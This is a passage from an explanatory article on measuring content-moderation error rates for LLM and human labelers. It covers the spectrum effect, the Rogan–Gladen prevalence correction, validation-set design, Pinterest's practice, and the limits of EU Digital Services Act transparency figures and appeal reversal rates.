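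AltRA-Test measures agreement, so it can't detect mistakes that the LLM shares with the human reviewers. It can also penalize an LLM for correct decisions. If all of a platform's reviewers wrongly believe that drawn nudity is allowed, an LLM that correctly flags the drawings will lower the panel's agreement and may fail the test. A platform with expert labels can avoid this by testing the LLM against them, with separate margins for recall and the false-positive rate.

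## Applying gold-set error rates to the live platform

Most content on a live platform, such as a photo of a sofa or a birthday cake, is much easier to judge than the items in a gold set. The invented reviewer wrongly flags 13.1% of the acceptable gold items. That rate is high because Tian and colleagues oversample edge cases, so many of the acceptable items look a lot like violations. At the same rate on the live platform, the reviewer would flag about one in eight harmless pictures as adult content, and trained reviewers don't make that many mistakes.

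Suppose that half of the 420 acceptable gold items are borderline, such as swimwear and nude art, and the other half are ordinary. If the reviewer wrongly flags 26% of the borderline items and 0.2% of the ordinary ones, the overall rate is 13.1%. On the live platform, perhaps only 1% of acceptable content is borderline. The reviewer's false-positive rate there would be

0.01 × 26% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.46%,

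or about 1/29 of the gold-set figure.

Two labelers can also have the same error rate on the gold set but different rates on the live platform. A second labeler that wrongly flags 25.2% of borderline items and 1% of ordinary ones would match the reviewer's 13.1% error rate on the gold set, but its live rate would be 1.24%, nearly three times the reviewer's. In the gold set, the difference would appear only as about two errors among the 210 ordinary items, compared with one or none for the reviewer.

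The same pattern appears in real data. In Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky test, Gemini 3.5's false-positive rate was about 1.5% on random posts and 68% on posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful.

### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses the example of diabetes, which doctors diagnose when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. Measurement error rarely changes the diagnosis for someone whose true level is 4 or 12, but it can easily push someone at 6.9 over the cut-off. A test's error rates therefore depend on how many of the people tested are close to the cut-off. Moderation policies also set a cut-off on a continuum, for example from swimwear to nudity.

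Recall and the false-positive rate may not be fixed properties of a labeler, even though their formulas don't contain the violating share. Ledley and Lusted assumed that the sensitivity and specificity of medical tests depended on the disease and not on the population tested, as *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* recounts. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a shift of the whole population toward healthier values, which lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, each by up to 30%. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence.

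The direction of the error depends on how researchers choose the cases. In an example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that compares hospital patients who have an infection with orthopedic patients. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time according to the hospital figures, but only 50% according to the general-population figures. The hospital study overstated the test's accuracy because it included few doubtful cases. A gold set full of edge cases has the opposite effect, making a labeler's false-positive rate look higher than it is on the live platform.

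The effect on recall is harder to predict. If a gold set contains many subtle violations, recall may be higher on the live platform. But live violations that nobody has reported and no classifier has flagged may be even subtler. In the Bluesky test, Gemini 3.5's recall was lower on random posts than on posts resembling moderated ones, although the random sample contained very few violations.

The better choice of labeler can change if false-positive rates on live content differ from those on the gold set. At 1% prevalence, using gold-set rates, GPT-5 with the balanced prompt is a better choice than the reviewer only if a miss is worse than about 121 false alarms. If both labelers' false-positive rates were 29 times lower on live content and their recalls stayed the same, that threshold would be about 4 false alarms.

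### Small false-positive rates and large errors in prevalence

Even a very low false-positive rate can distort a prevalence figure. With r and f now as recall and the false-positive rate on live content, and x as true prevalence, measured prevalence is still r·x + f·(1 − x). Dobi and colleagues give the example of a policy that 0.1% of views violate and a labeler with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Out of a million views, 1,000 violate the policy, and the labeler catches 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000. Measured prevalence is therefore 0.19%, 90% above the true figure.

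The next table varies the two error rates while true prevalence stays at 0.1%:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags per million views | Wrong flags per million views | Measured prevalence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | +90% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 0.20% | +100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 0.15% | +50% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 0.10% | 0% |
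| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% | +989% |

Missed violations can lower measured prevalence only to zero, but false positives can raise it to many times the true value. When the true prevalence is 0.1%, a one-percentage-point change in the false-positive rate shifts measured prevalence 999 times as much as the same change in recall.

Informedness gives recall and the false-positive rate equal weight, so it is a poor guide to which labeler will measure prevalence correctly. A labeler with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% has an informedness of 94.0, compared with 89.9 for the labeler in Dobi and colleagues' example. But the first labeler would measure prevalence at about 1.1%, almost 11 times the true figure.

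For a platform that only wants to track changes in prevalence, a constant false-positive rate matters less than shifts in that rate. In the 0.1% example, one extra wrong flag per 10,000 harmless views would raise measured prevalence by 5.3%. Pinterest's typical configurations can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%, and larger shifts alert an employee, so a tiny change in the labeler could trigger an alert.

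Pinterest therefore treats sudden rises as suspect. It relabels the same items and sends specialists the flagged items that contribute most to the estimate. If the labeler caused the rise, Pinterest re-estimates the error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a team knows both error rates, it can solve the measured-prevalence equation for the true figure. Writing y for measured prevalence,

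y = f + (r − f)·x

x = (y − f)/(r − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. In the example, y is 0.1899%, so the correction gives (0.1899 − 0.1)/(90 − 0.1) = 0.001, or 0.1%, the true prevalence.

The correction gives badly wrong results when it uses error rates from a gold set. If true prevalence is 0.1% and the invented reviewer has a recall of 75% and a live false-positive rate of 0.46%, the reviewer will flag about 0.53% of views. If we put the gold-set false-positive rate of 13.1% into the formula, the estimated prevalence is (0.53 − 13.1)/(75 − 13.1), or about −20%. A negative prevalence is impossible, so the gold-set rate can't apply to live content. The share of views flagged is enough to rule it out, because a reviewer who flags 0.53% of all views can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.53% of the harmless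 ones.

Even with rates from the right population, the corrected figure inherits the uncertainty in both of them. Its variance is approximately

[variance of y + x² × variance of r + (1 − x)² × variance of f] / (r − f)².

When x is 0.001, the formula multiplies the variance of recall by one in a million and the variance of the false-positive rate by almost one. Precision therefore depends on how many harmless items experts have verified. The next table continues the 0.1% example, with an LLM labeling 50,000 randomly chosen views:

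| Violating items verified | Harmless items verified | 95% margin on the corrected prevalence of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.22 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | ±0.081 points |
| 100 | 100,000 | ±0.048 points |
| Error rates known exactly | – | ±0.042 points |

A balanced validation set of 2,000 items is useless here, because the team would expect only one wrong flag among its 1,000 harmless items. By chance it could easily see none, which would put the corrected prevalence at about 0.2%, or three, which would put it below zero.

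### Intervals and the choice of validation items

Lee and colleagues turn this variance into a confidence interval. They add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary error to each class of validation items, so that a small sample with no errors doesn't produce an estimated error rate of exactly zero. In simulations of an LLM judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at a few values where the errors cancelled out. These conditions differ greatly from those of a platform measuring a 0.1% prevalence, where normal approximations are less reliable.

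They also derive how to divide a fixed number of validation labels. In the terms used here, the best ratio of harmless to violating items is roughly

(1/y − 1) × √(f/(1 − r)).

For the 0.1% example, this comes to about 53 harmless items for each violating one. The rule uses measured prevalence in place of true prevalence, which is about half as large here and would make the best ratio about 105 to 1. Either way, nearly all the labels should go to harmless items, whereas a gold set for comparing labelers works best with a fairly even split.

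Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates for this rule from a small pilot, such as 10 items of each kind. That may be enough when a judge is wrong 30% of the time, but 10 harmless items are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 5%.

It may also be better to skip the LLM and estimate prevalence directly from expert labels on a random sample of views, if the team can afford them. Applying Lee and colleagues' comparison to the 0.1% example, with unlimited LLM labels, gives the expert estimate about a quarter less variance than the corrected LLM estimate. If the LLM's false-positive rate were 0.01% instead, the LLM estimate would have about a quarter of the expert estimate's variance. The LLM helps when its false-positive rate is well below the prevalence. It can also help when its error rates are stable enough for the team to reuse one set of validation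 labels over many days.

### When the correction survives a change of dataset

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the validation set and the live platform have different shares of violating items, as long as the labeler's probability of flagging a violating item is the same in both, and so is its probability of flagging a harmless one. In their simulation, the share of positive cases ranged from 25% to 75% in the validation data and stayed at 50% in the data being measured. Of the estimates they tested, only theirs remained unbiased.

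One alternative takes the average difference between the human and LLM labels in the validation set and adds it to the LLM's figure. On the running example's gold set, 58% of items are violating and the reviewer flags 49%, so this method would add 9 points, raising a measured prevalence of 0.53% to about 9.5%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids that problem but is still subject to the spectrum effect, because harmless gold items are more likely to be wrongly flagged than harmless live ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail when something besides the true label, such as an answer's length or style, affects the judge. They suggest estimating error rates separately for each kind of item and combining the results. A platform could do this for borderline and ordinary content, but it would still need a great many verified ordinary items, because ordinary content makes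 up nearly all of its traffic.

### How Pinterest validates its live figures

Dobi and colleagues avoid the problem by taking validation items from the live samples. Each day they send people a random subsample of the items that the LLM has labeled for the prevalence figure. Both samples overrepresent items with many views and high risk scores, so the team weights each item to correct for this. The error rates then apply to views across the whole platform.

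Weighting by views can change the error rate considerably. Suppose a labeler wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 harmless items, a rate of 0.1%. If those 10 items have 1,000 views each and the others have 100 each, the wrongly flagged items account for about 1% of harmless views. Pinterest needs the 1% rate for its correction because it measures prevalence in views.

The people who check the items must be extremely accurate. Suppose they catch every violation in the 0.1% example but also mislabel 0.5% of harmless views as violating. Their mistakes would outnumber the real violations by five to one. The LLM would correctly pass nearly all of the mislabeled views, so its recall would seem to be about 15% instead of 90%. The correction would then give a prevalence of 0.6%, the same figure the checkers' labels would give without it. Sending the items on which the LLM and the checkers disagree to specialists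 would catch most of these mistakes.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. As a rule of thumb, it starts correcting when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between LLM and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the 0.1% example, the false-positive rate is more than half of measured prevalence, so Pinterest would correct the figure.

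The first part of the rule limits only the error from false positives. When the false-positive rate is exactly a tenth of measured prevalence, a labeler with 90% recall estimates prevalence almost exactly, because its false negatives and false positives cancel out. With 50% recall, the estimate would be 44% too low. A steady underestimate like this is a serious problem when publishing a prevalence level, though it has little effect on trends.

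Checking the rule also takes many labels. If measured prevalence is 0.1%, the limit on the false-positive rate is 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below this limit, a team would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen harmless views and find no wrong flags.

### What European law requires platforms to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall. The template has no field for the false-positive rate, which appears only as one example of what a platform might discuss in its written description.

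The instructions call for all three figures "for automatically removed content", but recall calculated only on removed items would always be 100%, because the system flagged every violation among them. To measure recall, a platform also has to include items that its system left up, and the template lets it choose which ones as long as it describes its method.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. If a platform calculated accuracy A, precision P and recall R on the same items, the violating share of those items must be

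(1 − A) / [1 − R + R(1 − P)/P].

The last column below applies this formula to the published figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
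| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% (impossible) |

These figures can't be used to rank the platforms. YouTube's accuracy is no different from what a system would score by removing nothing, because the system it measures catches almost no violations. Pinterest's three figures imply a false-positive rate of about 11%, though with rounding it could be anywhere from roughly 7% to 21%. Such a rate is plausible for content already under suspicion, but not for everything on Pinterest. Snapchat can't have calculated its three figures on the same set of items.

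TikTok's DSA report gives its recall as 93.8%, but that figure may measure something else. Social Media Today reports the same number as the share of violating content that TikTok's automated systems acted on without human review. If that share counts only the violations TikTok found, it measures how much of the enforcement was automated and leaves out the violations TikTok missed.

The language breakdown is also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that Pinterest provided none, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

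The European Commission also requires a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that go to illegal or rule-breaking content. The template has no field for the error rates of the labels used to calculate this prevalence figure. Without those error rates, readers can't tell whether the true prevalence behind a reported 0.19% is 0.19% or 0.1%.

### Errors found on appeal

People may also mistake the rate of successful appeals for an error rate. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through internal complaints. This percentage excludes decisions that nobody contested.

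Suppose that a platform has a million harmless posts and wrongly removes 1,000 of them, for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also correctly removes 9,000 violating posts, so 10% of its removals are mistakes. If half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with a tenth of those whose posts were correctly removed, the platform receives 1,400 appeals. If it decides them all correctly, it reverses 500, or 36%. If half as many rule-breakers appealed, the reversal rate would rise to 53%, although the platform's moderation would be no worse.

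Disputes about content that stayed up have the same limitation. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA, reviewed 1,400 platform decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The platforms' miss rate could be much higher or lower, since these are cases that someone cared enough about to take to an outside body. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* recounts that experts commissioned by Facebook advised it in 2019 to publish reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy. They also asked for precision and recall for both human and automated decisions.
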